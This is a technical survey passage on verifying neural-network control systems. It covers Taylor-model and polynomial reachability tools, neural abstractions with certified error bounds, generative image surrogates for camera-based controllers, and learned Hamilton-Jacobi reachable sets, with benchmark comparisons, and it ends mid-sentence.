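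### Taylor models, one neuron at a time

A Taylor model is a polynomial p together with an error interval I, also known as the remainder. It encloses a function g over a given region if g(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in that region. The polynomial need not come from a Taylor expansion, so the polynomials from Sherlock and ReachNN are also Taylor models once their error bounds are added.

Taylor models are useful because a verifier can calculate with them. To add two, it adds their polynomials and their remainders. The product of p + I and q + J has the polynomial pq, and the verifier encloses pJ, qI and IJ in a new remainder. It also moves terms above the degree limit into the remainder. Tools such as Flow\* use the same arithmetic to solve differential equations, so one polynomial can describe the current state in terms of the initial state across many control steps.

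Verisig 2.0 carries Taylor models through the network layer by layer. At each neuron, it uses a Taylor expansion around the middle of the input range. The Lagrange remainder formula bounds the error using the next derivative of the activation function. For the degree-2 expansion of tanh between −1 and 1, this is the third derivative, which is at most 2 in absolute value, so the error is at most 2/3! = 0.333. The true maximum error is 0.238. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the same formula gives a bound of 0.00033, so the approximation is much more accurate on narrow ranges.

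Verisig 2.0 uses derivatives of the activation function, so it handles sigmoid and tanh but not ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. The original Verisig rewrote a sigmoid or tanh network as extra differential equations. Each neuron became a new state variable, which made the analysis slow.

The main weakness of Taylor models is that their remainder is a plain interval, which doesn't record where the error came from. Suppose two errors e₁ and e₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and difference, and the next computes the sum and difference of those. The results are 2e₁ and 2e₂, which lie between −2 and 2. If the verifier encloses the errors in intervals after each layer, it gets a range of −4 to 4 for each result.

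POLAR reduces this growth with symbolic remainders. It stores an error interval together with the matrix that later layers apply to it, and computes the resulting range only at the end. In the example, it would multiply the two matrices first and get the correct range of −2 to 2. The nonlinear terms still create new interval errors.

For each neuron, POLAR also tries a Taylor expansion and a Bernstein polynomial, and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after the verifier substitutes the neuron's uncertain input. As in the earlier ReLU examples, the more accurate approximation of the activation doesn't always give the tighter result. Bernstein polynomials require only a continuous function, so they also work for ReLU.

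(Huang and colleagues state that a Bernstein polynomial of degree k equals the original function at k + 1 points. The formula guarantees this only at the two ends. For the lane controller, it gives 0.05 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. This does not affect soundness, because POLAR bounds the error separately.)

The approximation methods differ in how they obtain coefficients and bound the error. The table includes the quadratic method of Kochdumper and colleagues, which propagates polynomial zonotopes through the network.

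| Method | Function replaced | Source of coefficients | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock extension | Whole controller | Fitted by least squares | Linear pieces and an optimiser |
| ReachNN | Whole controller | Formula using sampled outputs | Samples and a slope limit |
| Verisig 2.0 | Each activation | Formula using derivatives | Lagrange remainder |
| POLAR | Each activation | Either of the two formulas above | The matching bound from above |
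| Polynomial zonotopes | Each activation | Least squares or a formula | Exact for ReLU, otherwise samples and a slope limit |

### How much the remainder matters

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and three control inputs. POLAR enclosed the reachable states over 50 control steps in 1,533 seconds. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three steps, and by the fourth its remainders had grown to about 10¹⁵. Verisig 2.0's enclosure was still sound, but it was too large to be useful for determining where the quadrotor could be.

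They then switched off parts of POLAR to see what each contributed. With each initial range extending 0.1 either side of its centre and polynomials of degree 3, basic Taylor arithmetic left a remainder 0.0018 wide on one state variable after 50 steps. Adding symbolic remainders alone reduced this to 0.00022, while adding Bernstein polynomials alone reduced it only to 0.0017. With ranges extending 0.4 either side, the analysis completed the 50 steps only with degree 4 and both features, even though POLAR used Bernstein polynomials for just 3.25% of the activations.

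With degree 4 and both features, doubling the range of the initial set from 0.2 to 0.4 on either side increased the remainder from 0.00081 to 0.037 and the time from 396 to 1,533 seconds. A larger initial set gives the neurons wider input ranges, over which polynomials are less accurate.

The number of neurons affects the size of the polynomials less, because every polynomial is written in terms of the initial state. With 12 state variables and degree 4, a polynomial can have at most 1,820 terms, however many neurons the network has.

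### Comparing the tools

Kochdumper and colleagues write the control outputs in terms of the same parameters as the states, so combining the two sets preserves which output belongs to which state. Their verifier then advances the dynamics with the control input as an extra state variable, held constant until the next reading.

This method proved the property for 17 of the 18 combinations of system and network tested, usually in less time than any of the other tools compared. The table gives the times in seconds for six of the seven tanh controllers. "Failed" means only that the tool did not prove the property. ACC is an adaptive cruise control system.

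| Benchmark (state variables) | Verisig | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN | POLAR | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (2) | failed | 48 | failed | 25 | 8 |
| B2 (2) | failed | failed | failed | 3 | failed |
| B3 (2) | 98 | 43 | 128 | 38 | 3 |
| B4 (3) | 23 | 11 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| B5 (3) | failed | 168 | failed | 31 | 2 |
| ACC (6) | failed | 1,512 | failed | 312 | 2 |

Systems with few state variables are not always easy to verify. The polynomial-zonotope method failed on B2, which has only two, while POLAR verified it in three seconds.

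On the ReLU controllers, the tools compared with polynomial zonotopes were Sherlock and JuliaReach, which encloses the network's outputs with zonotopes. Sherlock failed on an airplane model with 12 state variables, while JuliaReach took 29 seconds and polynomial zonotopes took 7. On TORA, Sherlock took 30 seconds, JuliaReach took 2,040 and polynomial zonotopes took 13. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute JuliaReach's difficulties to the dependencies it loses when it converts Taylor models into zonotopes.

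The times in this comparison are only a rough guide to speed. Kochdumper and colleagues measured their own method and took the other times from three earlier papers, which used different machines. They wanted each tool to run with settings its own developers had tuned, so both hardware and settings affect the times. On the cruise control benchmark, Verisig 2.0 took 1,512 seconds in their table but 3,344 seconds when Huang and colleagues ran it on a single processor core.

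Failures can depend on settings too. ReachNN failed on B2 in the table, yet Huang and colleagues used it to verify the same benchmark in 73 seconds. Hardware alone can't explain the differences of a hundredfold or more, but a twofold or threefold difference may not mean much.

### Enclosing the dynamics with linear pieces

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a ReLU controller exact and simplifies the dynamics, whereas the methods above replace the controller with a polynomial. The method applies to systems that move in discrete steps, where the next state is the current state plus the changes due to the dynamics, the control and the disturbance.

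The method first encloses each function of one variable, such as a cosine, between two chains of straight line segments. Where the function bends upwards, segments joining points on the curve form the upper chain and tangents form the lower one. Where it bends downwards, tangents form the upper chain and the joining segments form the lower one. An optimiser chooses where the segments meet to keep the area between the chains small. The chains are on the correct sides of the function by construction, so they don't need a separate error bound.

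Shorter lines make the enclosure tighter. For x², a line joining two points on the curve a horizontal distance h apart is at most h²/4 above the curve, so halving h reduces the maximum gap to a quarter. But covering the same range with shorter lines requires more of them, which makes the problem larger.

Most dynamics involve several variables. In a simple model of a car, the velocity along one axis is v cos(θ), where v is the speed and θ is the heading. The method bounds v and cos(θ) separately, places both sets of bounds on a shared grid of points, and combines them into bounds on the product. It interpolates these bounds linearly between grid points, so the verifier can write the dynamics as a mixed-integer linear program and add the ReLU controller exactly, with one binary variable for each undecided neuron. Solving for the smallest and largest value of each state variable gives a box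 that contains every possible next state.

On a set of benchmarks, this method performed better than CORA, the toolbox that includes the polynomial-zonotope method, and OVERTVerify, an earlier optimisation-based tool. The published version, *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026), reports an order of magnitude improvement over the previous state of the art. That figure can't be placed in the 2022 table, because most results in that table are for systems that change continuously between readings.

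### One step at a time or several together

A verifier that reduces the reachable set to a box after every step suffers from the wrapping effect, even if it handles the network exactly. It can instead put several steps into one optimisation problem, keeping the intermediate states as variables linked by the equations and drawing a box only at the end. For the rotating square, solving eight steps together would give the original square instead of one 16 times as wide.

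Researchers call the stepwise approach concrete and the several-step approach symbolic. Each step in a symbolic analysis adds another copy of the network and the dynamics to the optimisation problem, so verifiers often combine the two approaches. They first compute boxes step by step, then use them to bound the variables in a symbolic problem.

### Working backwards from the target

Backward reachability starts from a target and finds the states that lead to it. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) develop methods for this in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. When the system has disturbances, "the states that lead to it" can mean either the states that can reach the target or the states that are certain to reach it.

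Suppose a disturbance can push the vehicle from the lane example by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step, and the target is the region from −0.5 to 0.5. A vehicle that starts between −1 and 0.667 will be in the target after one step, whatever the disturbance. A vehicle that starts between −1.5 and 1 can be there after one step if the disturbance is favourable. From 0.9, for example, the next state lies between 0.44 and 0.64.

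To prove that a system avoids an unsafe region, the verifier needs the set of states that may reach that region, and any error has to make the set larger. An enclosure meets this requirement. Proving that a system reaches a goal requires the set of states that must reach it, and an enclosure is unsuitable there because any error has to make that set smaller.

For the unsafe region, Akinwande and colleagues start with the whole operating range and solve for the smallest and largest values of each state variable that could lead to the target. These values define a smaller box, and they repeat the process because they can enclose the dynamics more tightly on it. In their tests, they stopped when the improvement fell below 1% or after ten rounds. Stopping early is safe because every box contains all the states that could lead to the target.

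CRISP looks for a box of states that all reach the goal. It samples states, uses forward analysis to check which of them are certain to reach the goal, and proposes the largest box that fits within the convex hull of the successful samples. Some states between the samples might still fail, so a forward analysis of the entire box has to confirm that every state in it ends up inside the goal.

FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it computes sets forward from the initial states and backward from the goal, then checks that the forward set lies inside the backward set where they meet. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, it checks that no forward set overlaps the region and that the last forward set contains no state that may reach the region in the remaining steps.

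Backward steps take more computation than forward steps, so Akinwande and colleagues use forward analysis for at least three quarters of the steps. They divided TORA's 20 steps into 15 forward and 5 backward, and a car model's 50 steps into 47 forward and 3 backward. They report that their backward methods significantly outperform earlier ones and that combining the two directions improves on forward analysis alone. The test systems are still small, with at most six state variables. On the largest system, the two earlier backward tools timed out unless they used a coarser enclosure of the dynamics.

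### What a time-limited proof covers

All of these methods analyse a fixed number of steps. A proof for 50 steps of 0.2 seconds covers only the first ten seconds of operation. Suppose a badly controlled vehicle starts within 0.1 of the lane centre and its distance from the centre grows by 5% per step. A verifier could correctly prove that it stays within 0.5 for 30 steps, but the vehicle can pass 0.5 at step 33.

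A time-limited analysis can sometimes give a permanent guarantee. In the first lane example, every state between −1 and 1 leads to a state between −0.5 and 0.6, within the original range. If the controller and dynamics do not change, the same holds at every later step, so the vehicle always stays between −1 and 1. A proof that a system reaches its goal by a deadline need not provide a permanent guarantee. Other methods prove permanent safety or stability by constructing certificates, such as a barrier function that no trajectory can cross, but Akinwande and colleagues note that these are often hard to compute.

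A proof about a discrete-step model is limited in two further ways. It covers the states at each step but not those in between, so a vehicle that moves two metres per step could pass through a one-metre-thick barrier without being inside it at any step. The model may also replace the differential equation with an update that adds the current rate of change, multiplied by the step length, to the state. For a frictionless oscillator (ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁) with steps of 0.2 seconds, this update makes the swings 2.7 times as large after 50 steps, although the true swings stay the same size. A verifier could include the difference in the disturbance, but only after someone has proved a limit on it.

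Even a continuous-time proof covers only the initial states and disturbances the user specified. Dutta and colleagues also assume that the network computes its output instantly, so the model would need to include any delay in a real controller. All of the proofs take the equation f as given, so if engineers learned it from data, they also need to bound its error.

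## Can a trained network stand in for the system being verified?

A verifier can use a trained neural network in place of a physical system's equations when those equations are too hard to analyse or unknown. If the equations are known, the verifier can prove a bound on the network's error, and a proof about the network then carries over to the system. If engineers have only measurements or camera images, they cannot prove such a bound, and the result applies only to the network.

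### A network with a proved error bound

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, introduced the version that comes with a proof. Suppose that a system follows ẋ = f(x). A network N is a neural abstraction of f on a region X, with error bound ε, if

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X.

The verifier then analyses the system ẋ = N(x) + d, where the disturbance d can take any value of size up to ε at any moment. At each point of a true trajectory, the difference between f(x) and N(x) is one of the values that d can take. Every true trajectory in X is therefore also a possible trajectory of the network with its disturbance, so if none of the latter reaches an unsafe state, the true system doesn't either. (If the true system already has a disturbance of size up to δ, the network has to be within ε − δ of f.)

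The real system may be safe even if the abstraction has an unsafe trajectory, because that trajectory may need disturbances that never occur in the real system.

One of the test systems is a water tank whose level x follows ẋ = 1.5 − √x. The level starts between 0 and 0.01 and must stay below 2 for 2 units of time. A network with two ReLU neurons is enough for this:

N(x) = 1.375 − max(0, x) + ⅔ max(0, x − 1).

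The network's rate is within 0.125 of the true rate for every level from 0 to 4. With the disturbance always at its upper limit, the network's level rises to 1.39 by time 2, which proves the property. The true level reaches only about 1.30.

### Leaving the region

The error bound holds only on X, and the network can be arbitrarily wrong outside it. Between levels 0 and 1, the even simpler function 1.375 − x is also within 0.125 of the tank's true rate. If someone ran this function with its disturbance beyond that region, the computed level would never pass 1.5, but the real tank passes 2 before time 6 and settles at 2.25. At that level the function is off by 0.875, seven times the error bound.

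The verifier therefore has to check that the enclosure it computes for the abstraction stays inside X. This is enough because the true trajectory follows one of the abstraction's trajectories for as long as it remains in X, so if none of those leaves X, the true one can't either.

### Training the network and certifying it

Abate and colleagues alternate between two programs. A learner trains the network by gradient descent on sampled states, then the SMT solver dReal searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds the bound. If dReal finds one, the learner adds it and nearby points to the samples and trains again. If dReal proves that no such state exists, the network is a neural abstraction.

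The bound can be a target set in advance or an estimate from the samples plus a margin. An estimate is safe here because the solver rejects it if it is too low. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) applies the same check to networks with step-function and sigmoid activations.

Each possible pattern of active neurons in a ReLU network gives a region of states with its own linear equation. Abate and colleagues pass these regions to SpaceEx, a tool for systems that switch between linear equations. Their abstraction of a three-variable steam governor used 12 neurons and had 29 regions.

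Verifiers have long divided a state space into pieces with simpler equations, usually using a regular mesh. A trained network can instead put its pieces where the function bends most. On a model of a jet engine, a mesh of 32 pieces had an error bound of 0.33, while trained networks averaged 27 pieces and a bound of 0.077.

Neural abstractions work better than direct analysis on some systems and worse on others. Flow\*, which analyzes the system directly using Taylor models, verified the jet engine in 1.3 seconds and the steam governor in 62, compared with 215 and 219 for neural abstractions. But on a system with nested exponentials and sines, Flow\*'s error grew out of control, while the neural abstraction proved the property in 308 seconds. Flow\* also couldn't handle the water tank or two other systems with roots in their equations, because Taylor models rely on derivatives and the slope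 of √x grows without bound near zero. A neural abstraction requires only an error bound, so it worked on all three.

Certification took most of the time on the slower systems, including 194 of the 215 seconds for the jet engine. None of the systems had more than three variables, and SMT solving quickly gets harder as variables and neurons are added.

### Replacing the SMT solver

dReal is slow here because it has to reason about the nonlinear function f and the network together. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, remove the nonlinear part. They divide the region into boxes, and on each box with centre c they write

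f(x) = f(c) + J(c)(x − c) + r,

where J(c) is the matrix of slopes at the centre and r is a remainder with proved limits. What is left is a comparison between a ReLU network and a linear function, which a neural network verifier called Marabou can do with linear arithmetic. Marabou looks for a state in the box where the network could be more than ε from f if r took its worst value.

If no such state exists, the program certifies the box. Otherwise it continues by branch and bound, splitting the box in two whenever the counterexample is spurious. It also splits a box without running Marabou if the range of r is wider than ε.

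The tank's two-neuron network shows why splitting works. On the box of levels from 1 to 4, the remainder can be as large as 0.107. Adding this to the gap between the network and the linear function gives a possible error of 0.176 at level 4, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.15. The true error there is only 0.125, so the counterexample is spurious. After a split at 2.5, the possible error is at most 0.125 on the left half and 0.128 on the right, so the program certifies both.

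The program treats each output separately and splits mainly along the variables that make that output nonlinear. In the jet engine, one equation is linear and the other is nonlinear in only one of its two variables, so little splitting is needed. The boxes are also independent, so several processors can work on them at once.

The table gives certification times in seconds. The small networks have between 10 and 28 neurons, and the large ones have three hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

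| System | Small, dReal | Small, Mathiesen | Large, dReal | Large, Mathiesen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 0.02 | 0.02 | 459 | 0.56 |
| Jet engine | 27 | 4.4 | over 1 hour | 19 |
| Steam governor | 39 | 0.18 | over 1 hour | 69 |
| Exponential | 10 | 0.23 | over 1 hour | 3.9 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | over 1 hour | 2.1 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 4.6 | 0.08 | over 1 hour | 12 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | – | – | over 1 hour | 49 |
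| Sine 2D | – | – | over 1 hour | 69 |
| Nonlinear oscillator | – | – | 235 | 0.35 |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | – | – | over 1 hour | 95 |

dReal timed out on eight of the ten large networks, while the new method certified all of them on the whole region. The size matters because larger networks can have tighter bounds. For the water tank, the certified tolerance was 0.097 with the small network and 0.007 with the large one.

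The spacecraft is the seven-dimensional case, with five state variables and two controls (the size and angle of the thrust) as inputs. Mathiesen and colleagues list the tolerances for the other nine systems but not for this one, so it's hard to say how useful that certificate is.

These experiments certify the networks but don't use them to prove safety properties. Doing so could still be slow, since a larger network usually has more linear pieces, and Abate and colleagues found that many pieces are a serious burden for SpaceEx. The certified regions also don't always match the earlier safety problems. The tank's region runs from 0.1 to 10, which leaves out its starting levels of 0 to 0.01 in the problem above.

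### A network that predicts a whole trajectory

The most interesting experiment in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* is one where certification failed. The network predicts a trajectory of 50 steps at once, using an idea called a Koopman operator. Some nonlinear systems become linear if we describe them with additional variables. The system in this experiment is

ẋ₁ = −0.05x₁ and ẋ₂ = −x₂ + x₁².

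With a third variable z = x₁², the last equation becomes ẋ₂ = −x₂ + z, and z follows ż = −0.1z. All three equations are then linear, so multiplying by one fixed matrix advances the system one step. Finding suitable variables is rarely this easy, so researchers train a network to do it. An encoder turns the starting state into a longer list of variables, a learned matrix advances the list step by step, and a decoder turns each result back into a state.

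Mathiesen and colleagues trained such a network on 10,500 trajectories. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. They then tried to prove that every predicted value is within 0.1 of the true value when both variables start between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier finished in 163 seconds, certified 99.03% of the domain, and found 29 counterexamples. So the network's error exceeded the tolerance on some inputs even though its typical error was less than half the tolerance, and the validation score did not show where those inputs were.

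The failure was less widespread than the count of 29 suggests. The verifier counts each wrong output value separately, and all 29 came from two starting states, both near a corner of the domain. A prediction that is wrong at one step is likely to be wrong at several others. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that training data often under-represents corners, and suggest training on more states near them or on a larger domain.

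A partial certificate is still useful because an engineer can see from it which starting states to trust. dReal would have returned one counterexample and no information about the rest of the domain. The tolerance also covers all 50 predicted steps directly, so it holds for a certified starting state even if the trajectory later passes near the bad corner. An ordinary neural abstraction would need the whole trajectory to stay in the certified region.

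### Certifying a compressed network

A network can also replace another network. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five layers of 1,024 neurons to predict the next state of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They then trained a second network, with five layers of 128 neurons, to copy the first. This reduced the number of parameters from 4,205,571 to 66,947.

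A ReLU network has no second derivative to limit the Taylor remainder, so they used CROWN to bound the large network above and below by linear functions on each box. With a tolerance of 0.6, the run took 89 hours and 13 minutes and processed about 3.5 million boxes. They report that the run finished, but not what share of the domain it certified.

The tolerance measures how far the small network is from the large one, not from the Lorenz equations. If someone also proved that the large network is within 0.2 of the true next state, the small one would be within 0.8 of it.

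An error of 0.6 also matters more than its size relative to the variables' 60-unit range suggests, because it can occur at every step and each step covers only 0.02 units of time. Even without amplification, the errors could add up to 6 after ten steps, and a chaotic system does amplify them.

### How fast can a small error grow?

A limit on how steeply f can change gives a limit on the growth of the error. Let x(t) be the true trajectory and y(t) the trajectory of the network without any disturbance, both starting from the same state, and let e(t) be the distance between them. If f has Lipschitz constant L and both trajectories stay in the region, then

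1. the distance grows no faster than ‖f(x) − N(y)‖
2. this is at most ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + ‖f(y) − N(y)‖
3. which is at most Le + ε.

The fastest possible growth is therefore the solution of ė = Le + ε that starts at zero:

e(t) ≤ (ε/L)(exp(Lt) − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the limit is 0.017 at time 1, 1.47 at time 5 and 220 at time 10. A more accurate network helps little over long periods. With ε = 0.001, the limit still reaches 1.47 by time 7.3.

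Some systems reach this limit. If the true system is ẋ = x and the network computes ẏ = y + 0.01, then starting from zero, the true state stays at zero while the network's state grows to about 1.47 by time 5.

For other systems the formula is far too pessimistic. If the true system is ẋ = −x and the network computes −y + 0.01, the distance never reaches 0.01, because the system pulls both trajectories towards zero. The Lipschitz constant is 1 in both cases, so the formula can't distinguish them. For the water tank it gives no limit, since √x has no Lipschitz constant near zero, even though the two-neuron abstraction overestimated the level at time 2 by only 0.09.

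Running a reachability analysis on the network with its disturbance is therefore usually better than verifying the network alone and adding the formula's margin afterwards. The analysis can track how the system shrinks or amplifies each error. The formula is still useful as a warning of how large a small error at each moment can become.

### Why the universal approximation theorem doesn't help

People sometimes justify a network model by citing the universal approximation theorem. Its best-known version is that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer is within ε of the function everywhere on the region. The activation function can be almost any non-polynomial function.

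The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. It doesn't bound the error of a particular trained network, because training may not find a suitable one. For example, the theorem applies to the function in the Koopman experiment, so some network is within 0.1 of the true trajectories on the whole domain, but the trained network was not.

Networks with the same design can also give different results. Abate and colleagues trained networks with ten neurons on the exponential system from ten random starting points, and only five runs produced a certified error of 0.5 or less within 300 seconds. They cite the theorem as a reason to expect that a large enough network can meet the tolerance, but the error bound for each network comes from the solver.

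### Networks fitted to measurements

The theorem also appears in earlier work that analysed network models without an error bound. In *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models*, Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2018) studied a magnet that floats above an electromagnet and moves only up and down. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons to predict the magnet's position from its previous position and the current in the electromagnet. The data consisted of 4,001 pairs of currents and positions, and training ended with an error score of 0.000218.

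They then computed an enclosure of the positions that the network can predict over about 50 steps, for starting positions between 4 and 5 millimetres and currents between 0.1 and 1.1 amperes. Their method divides the inputs into cells and passes an interval through the network for each one, which took less than half a second. All 200 random trajectories they generated as a check stayed inside the enclosure.

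But the network generated those trajectories too, so they are evidence only that the enclosure contains the network's predictions, which the method already guarantees. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the enclosure contains all of the system's responses, which is true only if "the system" means the network. A real magnet could leave the enclosure despite the network's low training error. Xiang and colleagues did not go on to prove a safety property for the magnet.

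The gap could be partly closed in this case, because Xiang and colleagues also give an equation for the magnet's motion. A verifier could bound the difference between the next positions predicted by the network and the equation, then widen the enclosure by that amount at every step. The guarantee would then apply to the equation, but experiments would still be needed to check whether the equation describes the magnet.

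If there is no equation, the measurements alone can't provide the bound. Like any other samples, they have to be combined with a Lipschitz constant, which here must come from physics or an assumption. If the constant is assumed, the proof is valid only if that assumption is correct.

### Image generators in place of a camera

A controller that steers by camera is harder to verify because we would need to define the set of images it might receive, such as every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically. There is therefore no function f for a camera surrogate to approximate.

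In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. They replaced the camera with a network that generates images. The state has only two variables, the distance from the centreline and the heading error. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.)

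They used a generative adversarial network. It consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the two are trained against each other. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's state and two numbers between −1 and 1, which are meant to account for whatever else changes the picture, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, small enough for ordinary closed-loop verification.

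Making this tractable took drastic simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, while the controller received grey images of 8 by 16. A smaller network also replaced the generator, because verification tools of the time couldn't easily handle the original generator's design.

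Katz and colleagues tried two ways of training the smaller generator. When they trained it against the discriminator, it showed signs of mode collapse, or too little variety in its output. When they instead used supervised training on the original generator's outputs, its images closely matched the true ones. Too little variety makes a safety property easier to prove because the controller has to handle fewer images, so an easy proof could result from a bad surrogate.

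With the supervised version, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves to an area near the centre within a few seconds. The proof covers every image that the small generator can produce for the states and extra numbers considered, but not images from a real camera. The small generator copies a larger one, which learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of runway, and none of these steps has an error bound.

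Katz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose a way to measure part of it. For each training image, they use a verifier to find the closest image that the generator can produce, then examine the distribution of these distances. This allows a fair comparison between generators, but it covers only the images in the training set.

A distance could be used in a proof if every real image were shown to be within r of a generated one. Verifying the controller on all images within r of the generator's outputs would then be enough, much as ε becomes a disturbance in a neural abstraction. But proving that bound would require the missing definition of the real images.

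### Giving the variation a physical meaning

The extra inputs of a GAN have no physical meaning, so we can't tell which lighting or weather is covered by a proof for all their values between −1 and 1. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead uses a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, each with its own range. The proof then covers a stated set of conditions, at least as the generator depicts them.

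They train the generator by supervised regression to reproduce a simulator's images from the states and conditions that produced them. Training uses neither the controller's decisions nor the verification results, so it can't favour images that make the proof easier. Training takes less than a minute on one H100 processor. The generators reproduced images outside the training data more faithfully than the earlier GANs, which had up to 130 times as many parameters.

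The analysis allows the conditions to change freely from one step to the next, although Akinwande and colleagues kept them fixed within each training run. This adds unlikely sequences, such as lighting that jumps back and forth, which can make a safe controller harder to verify. The analysis still covers the sequences in which the conditions stay constant.

Their verifier first searches for failures by simulation, then uses forward and backward analysis on the states where it finds none. They tested it on a car's emergency braking system. With a GAN from earlier work in place of a greyscale camera, it classified the whole state space as safe or unsafe, whereas the previous best verifier left 38% undecided. With their own generator and colour images, it classified more than 80% of the state space, on a problem for which nobody had previously reported results.

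"Settled" states include those from which the system fails and those from which it is safe. Both verdicts are about the surrogate, so either could be wrong for the real system. A failure might depend on a generated image that no camera would take, and a state proved safe might be unsafe with a real image that the generator can't produce. Of the two verdicts, only a failure is easy to check, by recreating the situation in the simulator or on a test track.

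The better the model reproduces unseen images, the more likely the proof is to apply to the real car, but the model's accuracy is still an average over samples. As with adversarial examples, a difference too small to notice in a picture can change the controller's output. Akinwande and colleagues therefore say that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

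## Can the reachable set itself be learned?

We can train a network to represent the reachable set directly, without first fitting a model and computing the set from it. The network takes a state and estimates whether the system can reach an unsafe region from there. This can work for systems that are too large for the methods above, but training alone gives no guarantee. To get one, we have to prove a bound on the trained network's error or test the network on random states.

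### A value function whose sign marks unsafe states

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe region. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system out of the region and a disturbance tries to push it in. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the region's boundary, with a negative sign for states inside the region. The value V(x, τ) is the smallest value of g over the next τ units of time, starting from x, if both sides play as well as possible. If V is zero or negative, the state is unsafe because the disturbance can force the system into the region within that time; otherwise, the controller can keep it out.

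Suppose a vehicle is x metres from a wall. It can drive at up to 1 metre per second in either direction, and wind can push it at up to 1.5 metres per second. The vehicle's best choice is to drive away from the wall at full speed, but the strongest wind towards the wall still closes the gap at 0.5 metres per second, so V(x, τ) = x − 0.5τ. Over two seconds, the unsafe states are those within 1 metre of the wall.

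For most systems, V has no simple formula and comes from a partial differential equation. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write it as

max{∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x)} = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x).

Here ∇V contains the slopes of V in each state variable. H is the rate at which V changes along the system's motion when the controller acts to raise it and the disturbance acts to lower it. The term V − g(x) keeps V from exceeding the current distance, so a state inside the region counts as unsafe even if the system could leave. In the example, H is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and ∂V/∂τ is also −0.5, so the first term is zero, as required.

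Standard solvers compute V on a grid of states. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at about five state variables. With 101 points per axis, nine variables would need more than 10¹⁸ grid points.

### Training on the equation

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Ordinary supervised learning would need the true value at many sampled states, which the grid can't provide. The only values known in advance are at τ = 0, where V equals g.

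At other times, DeepReach trains the network on the equation itself. It samples states and times at random, differentiates the network there, and penalises the equation residual, which is the amount by which the left-hand side of the equation differs from zero. Unlike the residual of a fitted curve, this residual doesn't directly measure how far the network's values are from the true ones.

The known values at τ = 0 are essential because a constant function below g everywhere also satisfies the equation. Bansal and Tomlin therefore train the network on τ = 0 first and then gradually extend the time range. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a later variant that multiplies the network's output by τ and subtracts the product from g, so the values at τ = 0 are correct by construction.

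The network uses sine activations because the equation involves slopes, and a ReLU network's slope is constant on each linear piece. With ReLU, tanh or sigmoid instead, the mean squared error was about ten times as large.

Bansal and Tomlin tested DeepReach on a problem where one vehicle chases another and a collision means coming within 0.25 metres. With three state variables, the problem has an almost exact solution to compare against. The network's mean squared error was 0.00019, a typical error of about 0.014 metres, and it misclassified 0.43% of the volume. Training took 16 hours. When they rewrote the same problem with six variables, training took 17 hours and accuracy was similar.

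A version with three vehicles and nine variables took 20 hours. It found states from which the pursuer can force the other two vehicles to collide with each other. Analyzing each pair separately misses these states. These results suggest the learned sets are good, but Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network's inevitable errors make theoretical guarantees difficult.

### Moving the threshold

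An error bound on the learned value is enough to produce a sound set. Suppose the learned value is within ε of V at every state. An unsafe state has V ≤ 0, so its learned value is at most ε. If we mark every state with a learned value of ε or less as unsafe, the marked set therefore contains every unsafe state.

For the vehicle near the wall, suppose the network has learned x − 0.4τ. At τ = 2 it marks only the states up to 0.8 metres as unsafe and misses those between 0.8 and 1. Its error at this τ is 0.2 for every x, so raising the threshold from 0 to 0.2 recovers the true set. But where V is nearly flat, raising the threshold can also mark many safe states as unsafe. If V rose by only 0.1 per metre, the same increase would move the boundary by 2 metres.

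Training measures the equation residual, not the error in the value. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a connection between the two. If the network is within ε₁ of g at τ = 0, and its equation residual is never larger than ε₂ in either direction, then its value is within

ε₁ + ε₂τ

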